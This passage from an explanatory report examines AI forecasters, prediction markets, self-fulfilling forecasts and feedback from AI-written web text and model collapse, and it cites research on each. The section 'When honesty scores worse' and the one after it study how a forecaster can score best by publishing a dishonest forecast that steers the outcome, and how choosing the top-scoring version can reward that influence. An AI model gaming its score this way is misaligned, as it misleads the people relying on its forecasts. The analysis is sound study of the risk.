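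Such traders should lose money over time, which reduces their influence. Anyone who buys at 70 cents when the true chance is 55% loses 15 cents per contract on average. In the simulations, well-informed traders profited from the rich trader's mistake. But it takes many resolved contracts for these losses to reduce the traders' influence, and new users with the same model can replace those who have lost their money.

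### Agreement between platforms

Arbitrage can make prices for the same event agree across platforms, as it does across related markets on one platform, without adding any evidence. Someone who suspects that one market is wrong may therefore learn little by checking the price on another platform.

Suppose an echo has pushed Kalshi's price to 70%, while Polymarket's is still at the correct 55%. A bot can buy "no" on Kalshi for 30 cents and "yes" on Polymarket for 55 cents. It spends 85 cents and receives a dollar whether or not the event happens, so it doesn't need to estimate the event's probability. Its purchases push the two prices together. If it takes ten times as many contracts to move Kalshi's price as Polymarket's, the prices meet at about 69%, and the bot has moved the accurate price most of the way to the mistaken one.

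An AI forecaster that started from even odds and treated the two prices as independent evidence would multiply them and reach 83%.

Prices for the same event often differ between platforms. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, compared more than 100,000 events on ten platforms. About 6% had a matching or closely related market on another platform. Even in the busiest of these markets, prices typically remained 2 to 4% away from the level at which arbitrage would stop being profitable, after allowing for trading costs.

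Arbitrage between platforms is slow because a trader can't cancel a bet on one against the opposite bet on another, so both stakes stay locked up until the event resolves. The contracts may also differ in ways that are easy to miss. For New York's highest temperature, Kalshi uses a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket uses one at LaGuardia Airport. In the 2024 presidential election, Polymarket paid out when major news networks named the winner, while Kalshi waited for the inauguration. Before election night, the gap between their prices averaged about 3 cents after trading costs and sometimes reached 7.

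These gaps suggest that bots don't simply copy prices everywhere. But agreement between platforms still isn't strong evidence, because their traders read the same news and can see the odds on other platforms. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the agreement comes from bots, how much from traders copying prices by hand, and how much from independent research.

Arbitrage works better within a single platform, especially when traders can get their money back quickly. On Polymarket, a trader who bets against several candidates in one election can convert those contracts into cash and bets on the remaining candidates before the result is known. The platform offers no conversion in the other direction. In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) found that pricing errors were much rarer on the side where conversion is possible.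 They estimate that traders made $1.086 million through conversion and $32,000 by buying complete sets of contracts and waiting for the result. The $40 million estimate in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* covers a wider range of strategies, including trades across related markets.

Traders didn't need to know who would win to make this profit. Arbitrage makes prices consistent with one another, so that the chances implied for three candidates add up to 100%. If the true chances are 55, 30 and 15%, prices of 70, 20 and 10 cents are just as consistent as the correct prices.

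### Predicting the event or the other traders

In 1936, the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper contest in which readers choose the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose choices are closest to the average choice. A sensible entrant therefore tries to guess what the others will pick, knowing that they are doing the same.

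Unlike this contest, a prediction market ends with a payment that depends on the event. A trader who buys at 70 cents and holds the contract until that payment makes money on average only if the true chance is above 70%. But a trader who sells earlier can profit even if the true chance is 55%. If a new round of AI forecasts is likely to push the price to 78 cents tomorrow, the trader can buy today and earn 8 cents by selling after the rise. This trader profits from correctly predicting the feedback between forecasts and prices, and the purchase strengthens that feedback.

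Short-term trading also gives widely published forecasts too much influence, as Franklin Allen, Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed in 2006. Suppose every trader has seen an AI forecast of 70% and has done private research that deserves equal weight. One trader's research points to 40%, so she estimates 55% and would pay up to 55 cents for a contract she planned to keep.

If she plans to sell it tomorrow, she must guess what a buyer will think. The buyer will also have seen the 70% forecast. She doesn't know the buyer's research, but her best guess is that it points to 55%, so she expects the buyer to estimate 62.5%. If that buyer also plans to resell, the figure rises to about 66%. Each additional resale brings the price closer to the public forecast, even though nobody has misunderstood the evidence.

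The fixed end date limits this. On the last day, a buyer has nobody to sell to and cares only about the event. One-week contracts should therefore be less like Keynes's contest than three-year contracts. Someone who bets against a mistaken price on a long contract may be right about the event and still lose money. If the odds rise from 70% to 78% before falling, a bet against the event drops from 30 to 22 cents, and a trader who needs the cash then must sell at a 27% loss.

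### Crowd forecasts and polls

A forecaster on Metaculus who thinks a 70% median should be 55% can enter 55% and expect a better score if right, but cannot enter it repeatedly or stake more on it. If 60 of 100 participants copied a 70% AI forecast and the other 40 researched the question themselves and entered 55%, the unweighted median is 70%. The 40 can change it only by persuading some of the others. In a market, they could keep betting against the 70% price for as long as they had money and the price was wrong.

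The same rule protects the crowd forecast from a rich but mistaken participant. Crowd forecasts are therefore more vulnerable to many cheap copies of one AI model, while markets are more vulnerable to large sums bet on that model's forecasts.

Poll respondents lack even the forecaster's incentive, because they say how they will vote and earn nothing for predicting the result. If AI agents filling in online surveys have raised a candidate's average from 52% to 54.4%, no voter gains by answering differently to compensate. Rival pollsters can improve their reputations by finding the error, but they may not know about it until the votes are counted. Traders who suspect it earlier can bet against the candidate, which would correct the market's odds but not the poll average.

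## Forecasts that change the outcome

Betting against a mistaken price makes money because the payout depends on what happens. But if people act on the price, they can change what happens. Suppose a prediction market puts the chance of a sound bank failing at 30%, and a trader who has studied its accounts bets that it will survive. If depositors see the 30% and withdraw their money, the bank fails and the trader loses the bet, despite having read the accounts correctly.

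In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) tells a similar story about an invented bank in 1932. The bank is solvent until a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money, which makes the rumour true. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it come true.

A warning can have the opposite effect. If a traffic service announces an 80% chance of a jam on a bridge, drivers may take other routes and leave the bridge clear. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy", though "self-defeating" is now the usual term. If the bridge stays clear, the forecast will get a poor Brier score even though the warning was useful.

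A forecast's effect depends on how its readers respond to one another. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers avoiding a jam are hermits.

The investor George Soros built a theory of markets on reflexivity, the two-way link between beliefs and events. One of his examples was the boom in American conglomerates in the 1960s. Suppose a company has a million shares, earns $1 a share, and trades at $30 because investors expect it to grow. It buys another company that also earns $1 million but is worth only $10 million, and pays with 333,000 new shares. The combined company earns $2 million on 1.33 million shares, or $1.50 a share. Earnings per share have risen by half although neither business has improved,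 so the investors who expected growth seem to have been right. When they lose confidence and the share price falls, the company can no longer grow this way.

Critics object that Soros's theory is hard to test. It fits both booms that continue and booms that collapse, and it gives no rule for predicting when a boom will collapse. Soros answered that social theories can't meet the standards of physics, because the people they describe act on their own imperfect understanding. Even so, a claim about reflexivity can be tested only if someone specifies how much a given change in the forecast changes the event.

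### When a correct public forecast exists

In 1954, Herbert Simon asked whether a pollster could publish a correct election forecast if voters reacted to it, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked the same about forecasts of market prices. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the question to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong.

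The 1954 papers showed that, under fairly mild conditions, there is a stable forecast, meaning one that is correct given the effect of its own publication. Let R(P) be the true chance of an event after a forecaster publishes P. The true chance can't be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%. So if R has no sudden jumps, the forecast and the true chance must be equal for at least one P from 0% to 100%. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani used a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

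If a small change in a forecast can make the true probability jump, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose regulators rescue a bank whenever its published chance of failure is 50% or more. The true chance is 10% with a rescue and 80% without one. Every forecast below 50% is too low, and every forecast of 50% or more is too high. A forecaster who keeps correcting the last forecast will alternate between 80% and 10% indefinitely. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a similar example and notes that such jumps are common because people often act when a prediction crosses a threshold.

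Perdomo shows that a forecaster can get around the jumps by choosing forecasts partly at random. In the bank example, the forecaster could publish 49% four times in seven and 51% the rest of the time. Banks would then fail half the time, which is very close to the average forecast. But this meets only the weakest standard Perdomo considers, and it would be little help to a depositor, who would see 49% when the true chance was 80%.

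Even when a stable forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how the whole market works, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a correct forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

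### When honesty scores worse

Suppose the true chance of an event becomes 0.2 + 0.4p when a forecaster publishes a forecast of p. A forecaster who ignores this effect begins with 20%. Publishing 20% raises the true chance to 28%, publishing 28% raises it to 31.2%, and each later correction is 0.4 times the previous one. The forecasts settle at one third, because 0.2 + 0.4 × ⅓ = ⅓.

Now suppose the forecaster knows the formula and cares only about the Brier score. Substituting the true chance into the expected score gives 0.2 + 0.2p², which is smallest when p is 0.

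| Published forecast | True chance after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
| 20% | 28% | 0.208 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.222 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.250 |

The forecaster gets the best score by publishing 0%, which is 20 percentage points too low. The inaccuracy worsens the score by 0.04, but publishing 0% also makes the event less likely and therefore easier to predict, which improves the score by 0.062.

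The Brier score normally rewards honesty, because a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true chance. Statisticians call such a scoring rule strictly proper. This property depends on the assumption that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. Forecasters often leave that assumption unstated, but McCarthy made it explicit in 1956, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025).

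Other scoring rules have the same problem. Under the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, the forecaster in the example would score best by publishing a forecast between 18 and 19%, even though the true chance would then be about 27%. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases in which the only stable forecast doesn't score best. Under fairly general assumptions, the stable and best-scoring forecasts almost never coincide.

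They also found that, under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast of a yes-or-no event misses the truth by at most the strength of the forecaster's influence multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. In the example above, that limit is 0.4 × 50, or 20 points, and the error reaches it. In 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecasts were 0.10 from the truth on average, which is about how far off a forecast would be if it put one outcome 7 points too high and another 7 points too low. The cases were arbitrary, so they don't show how large such errors would be in real forecasting.

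Better scoring rules are possible for yes-or-no questions, but they would be hard to use. Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired, if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. These rules make accuracy far more valuable at some probabilities than at others. A person might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents near 50%. With three or more possible outcomes, no scoring rule can remove the error. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found a simple class of rules that deters manipulation on yes-or-no questions, in a model that includes audits.

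Forecasters can avoid part of the difficulty by making conditional forecasts, such as the chance that a bank will fail if depositors withdraw a tenth of their money. Publishing that forecast may change how much depositors withdraw, but it need not change whether the bank fails if they withdraw a tenth. A forecaster who wants a good score might still steer depositors towards whichever outcome is easiest to predict.

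Whether AI forecasters face this incentive depends on how developers train and choose them. A system trained on questions that have already been resolved can't affect the answers, so it gains nothing by distorting its forecasts. Under suitable conditions, forecasts become stable if developers repeatedly correct a system towards the outcomes that followed its last forecasts, because each correction treats those outcomes as fixed. The risk is greater if a company releases several versions to separate audiences and keeps the one with the best score. That version might have scored best because its readers made its forecasts come true.

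Prediction markets offer some protection. In a model by Oesterheld and colleagues, the market price is close to a stable forecast if each trader has little influence on the price. A small trader can do almost nothing to change the event by moving the price, so they bet on what will happen given that price. Many users who follow one AI forecaster could together act like a single large trader.

### Several correct forecasts

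A bank run can have more than one stable forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper's AI publishes a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and the true chance becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so each of these forecasts would be correct. Most depositors would stay calm if the AI published 10% and panic if it published 90%.

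Small differences in the starting forecast can then decide the outcome. By the same formula, a forecast of 55% produces a true chance slightly below 55%, and repeated honest corrections lower the forecast to 10%. Starting from 65%, the same process raises it to 90%. An AI forecaster that began with a market price of 65% could help cause a run that it would have helped prevent if the price had been 55%.

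The Brier score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the better outcome. Forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.09. A forecaster free to publish any number would get the best (lowest) expected score, 0.054, by publishing 100%, which would make the true chance of a run 94.6%. Publishing 0% would give an expected score of 0.081.

When everyone is a tracker, a public forecast can be easier to get right than a private one. If each person in a group of friends only wants to be with the others, nobody may be able to predict which of two bars they will choose. But if they all believe a published forecast that the group will meet at the Red Lion, they will go there. Palacio-Vera reaches the same conclusion in a formal model, where the forecaster's main difficulty is then being believed.

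### Retraining on outcomes the forecast has changed

Machine-learning researchers call a forecast performative when it affects what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) introduced the term to the field, and its framework covers any model whose use changes the data it is later applied to. For example, if a lender's model predicts that a borrower will default, the lender may charge a high interest rate, which may make default more likely.

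The paper distinguishes two kinds of good model. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from using the first. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a smaller expected error when each is scored on the data that its own use would produce. In the linear example, one third is the stable forecast and 0% is the optimal one. "Optimal" refers only to the score, not to whether the forecast is honest or its effects are desirable.

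Developers routinely retrain models on recent data, and this can lead to a stable model. According to the survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), retraining is certain to converge on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. The curvature of the error, γ, is how sharply the penalty rises as the model moves away from its best setting. The term β is how much a change in the data can alter the direction in which training pushes the model. For a single probability under the Brier score, γ and β are both 2, so the condition holds when a one-point change in the forecast changes the true chance by less than one point. The linear example satisfies this, since the change is 0.4 points. In the bank-run example, a one-point change in the forecast near 60% changes the true chance by more than a point,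 which is why corrections move the forecast away from 60%.

This resembles the feedback gain in the averaging model, where an error also fades if only part of it returns in the next round. But in that model, the forecasters' own readings of the evidence stayed fixed, and the aggregate settled between them. Here the evidence changes too, so a developer who waits for the forecasts to stop moving will find a correct forecast but won't learn what would have happened if nobody had published one.

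### Officials who follow forecasts

A forecast can lose its value if policymakers rely on it too heavily. *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) examines a proposal that central banks should adjust policy until private inflation forecasts match their target. Forecasters would allow for the bank's response. If they trusted the bank to succeed, they would always forecast the target, and the bank would learn nothing from the forecasts about how to adjust policy.

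Suppose the target is 2%, and higher energy costs will push inflation to 4% unless the bank acts. The bank sees only the private forecast, F. For every point by which F exceeds 2%, it reduces inflation by k points. The correct forecast must then satisfy F = 4 − k(F − 2), so

F = 2 + 2 / (1 + k)

The forecast is 3% if k is 1, 2.2% if k is 9, and 2.02% if k is 99. A more responsive bank keeps inflation closer to its target but gets a weaker signal of the energy shock from the forecast. In principle, the bank could still calculate the shock from a forecast of 2.02%. But at k = 99, a forecast error of 0.1 points would look like a shock of 10 points.

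Under strict targeting, the extreme case, the bank would do nothing if forecasters predicted 2%, and inflation would reach 4%. If they predicted anything higher, the bank would do whatever was needed to bring inflation back to 2%. Either way the forecast would be wrong. Bernanke and Woodford found that strict targeting usually has no consistent solution for this kind of reason, while looser rules based on forecasts can have several. They concluded that private forecasts may be useful to a central bank, but that it also needs its own model of the economy.

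The same problem could arise if Fed officials followed prediction-market odds. If they never wanted to surprise traders, they would raise rates when the odds of a rise were 95% and hold when they were 5%. The market would prove correct in both cases, whatever the state of the economy. The odds would then measure how traders expected officials to respond to the odds. An AI forecaster that copied them would predict the decision very well, but it would not give officials an outside view.

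There is no evidence that the Fed makes decisions this way. Before the December 2026 meeting, most of the visible influence went from policymakers to traders, who raised the odds of a rate rise as policymakers signalled one. The concern is stronger for officials who have little information of their own and might rely on a market's odds instead.

### Election forecasts and turnout

People may be less likely to vote if they think the result is certain. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) tested whether publishing candidates' chances of winning has this effect.

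Probabilities make a race look less close than vote shares do. In a survey of 4,151 Americans, some people read that a candidate would probably get 55% of the vote, and others read the equivalent forecast, that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning. The first group expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote and the second expected 64.6%. Of the people who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% gave almost the same number for the vote share, so some of the difference came from confusing the two.

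To see whether forecasts affected behavior, the researchers had 1,171 people play a voting game. In each of five rounds, players could pay $1 to vote for their team, which they were told would raise its chance of winning. They gained $2 if it won and lost $2 if it didn't. When the forecast moved from even odds to 70%, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points, and at 90% it fell by 6.9. The projected vote share had no detectable effect.

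Vote shares could still be harmful despite that last result. One extra point of vote share had almost as large an estimated effect as one extra point of probability, but the estimate was much less certain because the vote shares varied only between 40 and 60%. But real vote shares also vary much less than probabilities, so published probabilities could have the larger effect in practice.

Westwood and colleagues suggest that forecasts may have contributed to Hillary Clinton's defeat in 2016, when most forecasters gave her a large lead. To change the winner, forecasts would have to keep more of one candidate's supporters at home than the other's, and the game showed no sign that it mattered which team was ahead. The researchers rely on evidence that liberal audiences saw more of the forecasts. If the forecasts kept 1% of Clinton's supporters and none of Trump's at home in an evenly split state,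 she would lose the state by half a point. She lost Michigan by 0.2 points, so a small difference in turnout could have mattered, but nobody has shown that the forecasts caused one.

Field experiments found that close polls had little or no effect on turnout. Before the 2010 elections for state governors, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in *One in a Million*, showed some voters the real poll with the narrowest gap between the candidates and others the one with the widest. Those who saw the close poll thought a very close result was more likely, but official records showed they were no more likely to vote. In 2014 the researchers mailed similar information to about 80,000 households and could rule out that a close poll increased turnout by more than 0.8 percentage points compared with a lopsided one.

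These experiments are more realistic than a game, since people voted in actual elections. However, they used polls instead of probabilities, and many people may not have read the postcards. Westwood and colleagues cite other evidence of larger effects, including a study of French overseas territories where turnout was 12 points lower when exit polls came out before people there had voted. But an exit poll leaves much less doubt than a forecast, and campaigns may stop trying to bring out voters once the result seems clear. The direct effect of ordinary forecasts on turnout is probably small, but the evidence doesn't establish how small.

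Polls may also change which candidate people prefer. In a bandwagon effect, voters move towards the leader, and in an underdog effect, they move towards the candidate who is behind. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* describes a survey experiment in which people were more likely to support a party after learning that it was gaining. The experiment found no underdog effect. But Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that researchers disagree about how strong both effects are. The two effects would partly cancel out in a real election, and the preferences people state immediately after reading about a poll may not last until they vote.

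### Effects on markets

A mistake on the night of the 2018 US elections gives clearer evidence that forecasts move prices. At about 8:15 p.m., the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives because its model handled partial vote counts incorrectly. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt also rose above 50%, and that interest rates on US government bonds briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Financial experts attributed the rise in interest rates to fears of higher inflation under a Republican House. Some traders may have misread the same vote counts without looking at FiveThirtyEight, but the timing suggests that its forecast had some influence on the betting odds and interest rates, though it did not affect the votes.

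A pricing formula can have a longer-lasting effect. In 1973, economists published the Black–Scholes formula for valuing stock options, which give their owners the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the formula's effects on the market. Traders in Chicago began carrying sheets of values calculated from it and looked for options that were cheap or expensive by comparison. Their trades helped bring market prices closer to the formula. After the 1987 stock market crash, traders began paying more for protection against large falls, which moved prices away from the formula again.

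MacKenzie called the earlier change "Barnesian performativity", meaning that using a theory makes the world more like the theory. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, treats this as a new name for Merton's idea. It isn't certain how much of the change came from traders using the formula. Trading also became cheaper and easier in those years, which made the market more like the one the formula assumed. The formula may also simply have been a good guide to what options were worth.

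### Bettors who influence the result

People with money at stake have a more direct reason to influence a result, whether or not anyone believes the forecast. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for *The Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Jerusalem. Bettors on Polymarket were disputing whether a missile had struck Israel that day. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes how some of them threatened to kill him unless he rewrote the story, which he refused to do. CTech's *I knew I had reported accurately and would not change it* put the bet at $23 million and reported that Polymarket had blocked the accounts involved.

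The following month, someone may have tampered with a thermometer near Charles de Gaulle airport that Polymarket reportedly used to settle bets on the temperature in Paris. On 6 April the reading rose by 4°C in twelve minutes and passed 22°C, although other sources showed different figures, according to Euronews (2026). One user made almost €30,000 by betting heavily on more than 21°C when most people expected 18°C. A second odd reading followed on 19 April. Unconfirmed online rumours blamed a hair dryer. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the national weather service inspected the station and then complained to the police about tampering.

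Both cases involved the record of an event rather than the event itself. The bettors tried to change the report of a missile strike, and the suspected tampering changed a temperature reading. An AI forecaster could therefore be right about the event and still get a poor score, or learn from a false result.

Bettors on financial contracts can change the event they are betting on. Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts pay out based on whether the price ends the period higher than it started. If the two prices are nearly equal, buying a little bitcoin in the last few seconds could decide the result. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds a pattern in trading on the Binance exchange around the close of these contracts and attributes it to manipulation. In a typical five-minute period, about 105,000 one-dollar contracts trade on Polymarket and $3.15 million of bitcoin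 trades on Binance, so a small betting market can apparently affect a much larger one. Some trading near the close could also come from people protecting themselves against losses on their contracts.

### Accuracy without foresight

A forecaster's accuracy doesn't show whether the forecasts only predicted events or also influenced them. Suppose one forecaster publishes 33.3% for events that have a one-third chance whatever anyone says. Another publishes 33.3% for events whose true chance is 0.2 + 0.4p, where p is the published probability. In both cases, a third of the events happen on average and the expected Brier score is 0.222, so a longer record would not distinguish the two.

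Perdomo proves more generally that a forecaster can influence events and still pass demanding statistical tests that compare its forecasts with the outcomes. To someone who sees only the test results, it looks like a good forecaster that has no effect on events. Merton had made a similar point about self-fulfilling prophecies, warning that a false prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof".

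In the extreme case, an event's true chance becomes whatever the forecaster publishes. A forecaster who published 50% for every event would be perfectly calibrated, since half of the events would happen, but would have an expected Brier score of 0.25, as bad as guessing. One who published only 0% and 100% would get a perfect score, even if they chose between the two by tossing a coin.

Influence on outcomes probably explains little of the accuracy AI forecasters have shown so far. Many of the benchmark questions are about things like temperatures and official statistics, which forecasts can hardly affect, and few people saw the bots' answers in Metaculus tournaments before the questions resolved. Influence is a more plausible explanation when millions of people see a forecast and can act on it, as they could with a prediction of a bank run.

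Someone could tell the two forecasters in the first example apart only by changing what they publish. If both published 0% for a while, a third of the first forecaster's events would still happen, but only a fifth of the second's would.

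## Feedback through web text and training data

A market price can change within minutes, but an article that quotes it may stay online for years. This creates a slower feedback loop, in which a model's forecast appears in an article that a later model finds in a search or is trained on. By then, the forecast may no longer be attributed to a model.

Suppose that in March an AI forecaster gives a new drug a 70% chance of approval by the end of the year. A blogger publishes the figure and credits the model. A trade website rewrites the post and attributes the 70% to "analysts". In May a newspaper reporter who has read both writes that most forecasts put the odds at around 70%. In June a second AI forecaster searches for news about the drug and finds all three articles, which differ in wording, date and publisher. If it starts from even odds and treats the articles as independent evidence, it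 cubes the odds of 7 to 3 and forecasts 93%.

The second forecaster has little chance of noticing the mistake. The articles share no sentences, so a check for copied text would miss the connection. An AI-writing detector would not flag the newspaper story, because a person wrote it. If a developer later trains a model on these pages, the model may learn the optimism about the drug with no record of where it came from.

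Most research on this slower loop is about subjects other than forecasting, such as product recommendations, short stories and judgments of faces, so it applies to forecasts only by analogy. The main exceptions are Spiro's Metaculus study, which found no detectable influence of models on crowd forecasts, and work on training models to forecast.

### How much web text AI writes

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examines 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It estimates that by August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Detectors sometimes mistake human writing for AI writing, so the researchers used pages from before 2022 to estimate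 how often this happens and corrected for it.

The share of pages with AI text ranged from 11.6% on the best-connected websites to 27.5% on the least connected. AI text was also rarer on government and university sites than on commercial ones. An AI forecaster that sticks to official statistics and major institutions will therefore encounter less of it. But Visokay and colleagues cite an audit in which Russell and colleagues detected AI use in about 9% of 186,000 US newspaper articles from summer 2025, mostly at small local outlets.

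The 24% figure covers both old and new pages, and the share is higher among new articles. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) cite earlier research by their company, Graphite, which found that AI now writes about as many online articles as people do.

Chatbots cite many of these pages. For *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos asked four chatbots with web search 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. About 16% of the cited pages the researchers could read were AI-written, ranging from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot. The true share is probably higher, because their detector missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists and experts had identified as AI-written.

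Druck and Smith found a much larger share for ChatGPT, 42.7% in June 2026. Most of their questions asked for comparisons, such as the best restaurants in a city, and marketers have a reason to publish AI-written pages that answer such questions. The share was 27.5% on their more general questions. They also used a different detector and counted pages that were only partly AI-written. Neither study included questions about future events, so the share among an AI forecaster's sources could be quite different.

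### Do search systems favour AI-written text?

To test whether search systems favor AI-written text, researchers give a system two versions of the same passage, a person's original and a language model's rewording, and see which ranks higher. A high share of AI-written sources in search results isn't enough to show that a system favors them. If a quarter of the web is AI-written, a system that favors neither kind of text will still return a lot of it.

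In early tests, neural retrievers, which rank passages by how closely their meaning matches a query, generally favoured the AI version. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributed this to AI text's low perplexity, meaning that a language model can easily predict it. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) reproduced the preference in four retrievers, but all four had been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of questions matched with relevant passages. Retrievers without this kind of training had no consistent preference.

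After training on MS MARCO, one retriever, Contriever, switched from favoring human passages to favoring AI passages. On a set of scientific claims, the share of queries for which it ranked a correct human passage first fell from 27.7% to 24.0%, while the share for which it ranked a correct AI passage first rose from 22.7% to 31.0%. Xion and Nejdl also found little support for the perplexity explanation. When they measured perplexity with the retrievers' own internal representations, it matched relevance about as often as chance.

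*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, of 13 retrievers on 14 datasets, that supports the view that training creates the preference. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI text over human text on every dataset, while the other eight had mixed preferences. The effect was usually modest. In a typical case, AI passages took about 54% of the top five places, counting higher places more heavily.

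Their explanation is that, like AI text, passages people mark as relevant tend to be more fluent and use more specific words than other passages, so a retriever learns to score text with those qualities higher. This is plausible but incomplete, because the two qualities correlated only very weakly with the retrievers' scores, with no correlation larger than 0.033.

In these tests, both versions of a passage had the same meaning, so it made little difference to the reader which one ranked first. In the drug example, the preference would matter if it pushed a reporter's interview with a regulator below three AI-written articles repeating the 70%. Language models can also improve search results. In experiments with deliberately harmful pages, *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) found that a keyword search exposed about 19% of the harmful content, while ranking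 systems based on language models suppressed more of it.

### When a model reads its own answer

A model may give too much weight to an article based on its own earlier answer. Druck and Smith gave GPT-5.2 a set of web pages and asked it questions such as who the best Twitch streamers are, generating ten answers each time. They then had the model expand one answer into an article, added the article to the pages, and repeated the process for up to 30 rounds. They called a question "collapsed" when all ten answers named exactly the same people or products. In the largest experiment, with 742 questions, the share of collapsed questions rose from 7% to 74%. Collapse did not occur without the added articles.

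In a similar experiment, the model cited articles based on its own answers 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for human-written ones. Those articles answered the question more directly, which explains part of the gap. After adjusting for eight quality ratings, Druck and Smith found that being based on the model's own answer still raised an article's citation rate by 26 percentage points, while AI authorship alone did not raise it.

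The researchers suspect that models are biased towards their own writing but can't separate the effect of style from that of content, because an article is likely to seem useful to a model if it reaches the conclusion the model would have reached anyway. Their simulated web also gained no new human writing. Adding some would probably have slowed the collapse.

The questions had no single right answer, so the result carries over to forecasts only by analogy. Matching forecasts are not a problem in themselves, but a random error could become permanent. Suppose a model's ten forecasts range from 50% to 70% and average 60%. If someone publishes an article with the 70% forecast and every later run repeats it, the average rises to 70%, and averaging more runs no longer cancels the error.

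### Training on earlier models' output

An error can also reach a new model through its training data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes "model collapse", in which each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output and gradually loses information about the original data, starting with rare cases. Suppose 1% of articles about company mergers describe one that regulators blocked, and a model that matches this rate generates 100 articles to train the next model. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 describes a blocked merger. The next model would then treat a block as impossible, as would every later model trained only on its output. An AI forecaster with this history would give too little probability to unusual events.

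Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on the previous one's output. Performance worsened clearly when they kept none of the original text, but only slightly when they kept a random 10% of it for each generation. The models trained with the 10% also went through their training data ten times instead of five, so the original text may not account for the whole difference.

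Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text usually joins old text on the web instead of replacing it. When they trained small language models, errors grew if each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell if it was added to that data. One type of image model still got slowly worse even when the earlier data was kept. The original data for the language models were children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so this experiment shows that models can stay close to their starting data even if people didn't write it.

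They also worked out the difference mathematically for a simple linear model. If new data replace old data, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the tenth has ten times as much as the first. If data accumulate, generation n adds only 1/n² as much, and the total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds 1.65. The error stops growing, but it can end up almost two thirds higher than it would have been with the original data alone.

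That distinction resolves much of the later dispute. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes that the damage generally persists unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks towards zero. *Position* (2025) notes that accumulating data can stop errors from growing without limit even as the share of real data falls towards zero. Both can be right, because the first result concerns whether any harm remains and the second concerns whether it keeps growing. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but also constructs models that collapse despite it.

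### Learning from outcomes or from prices

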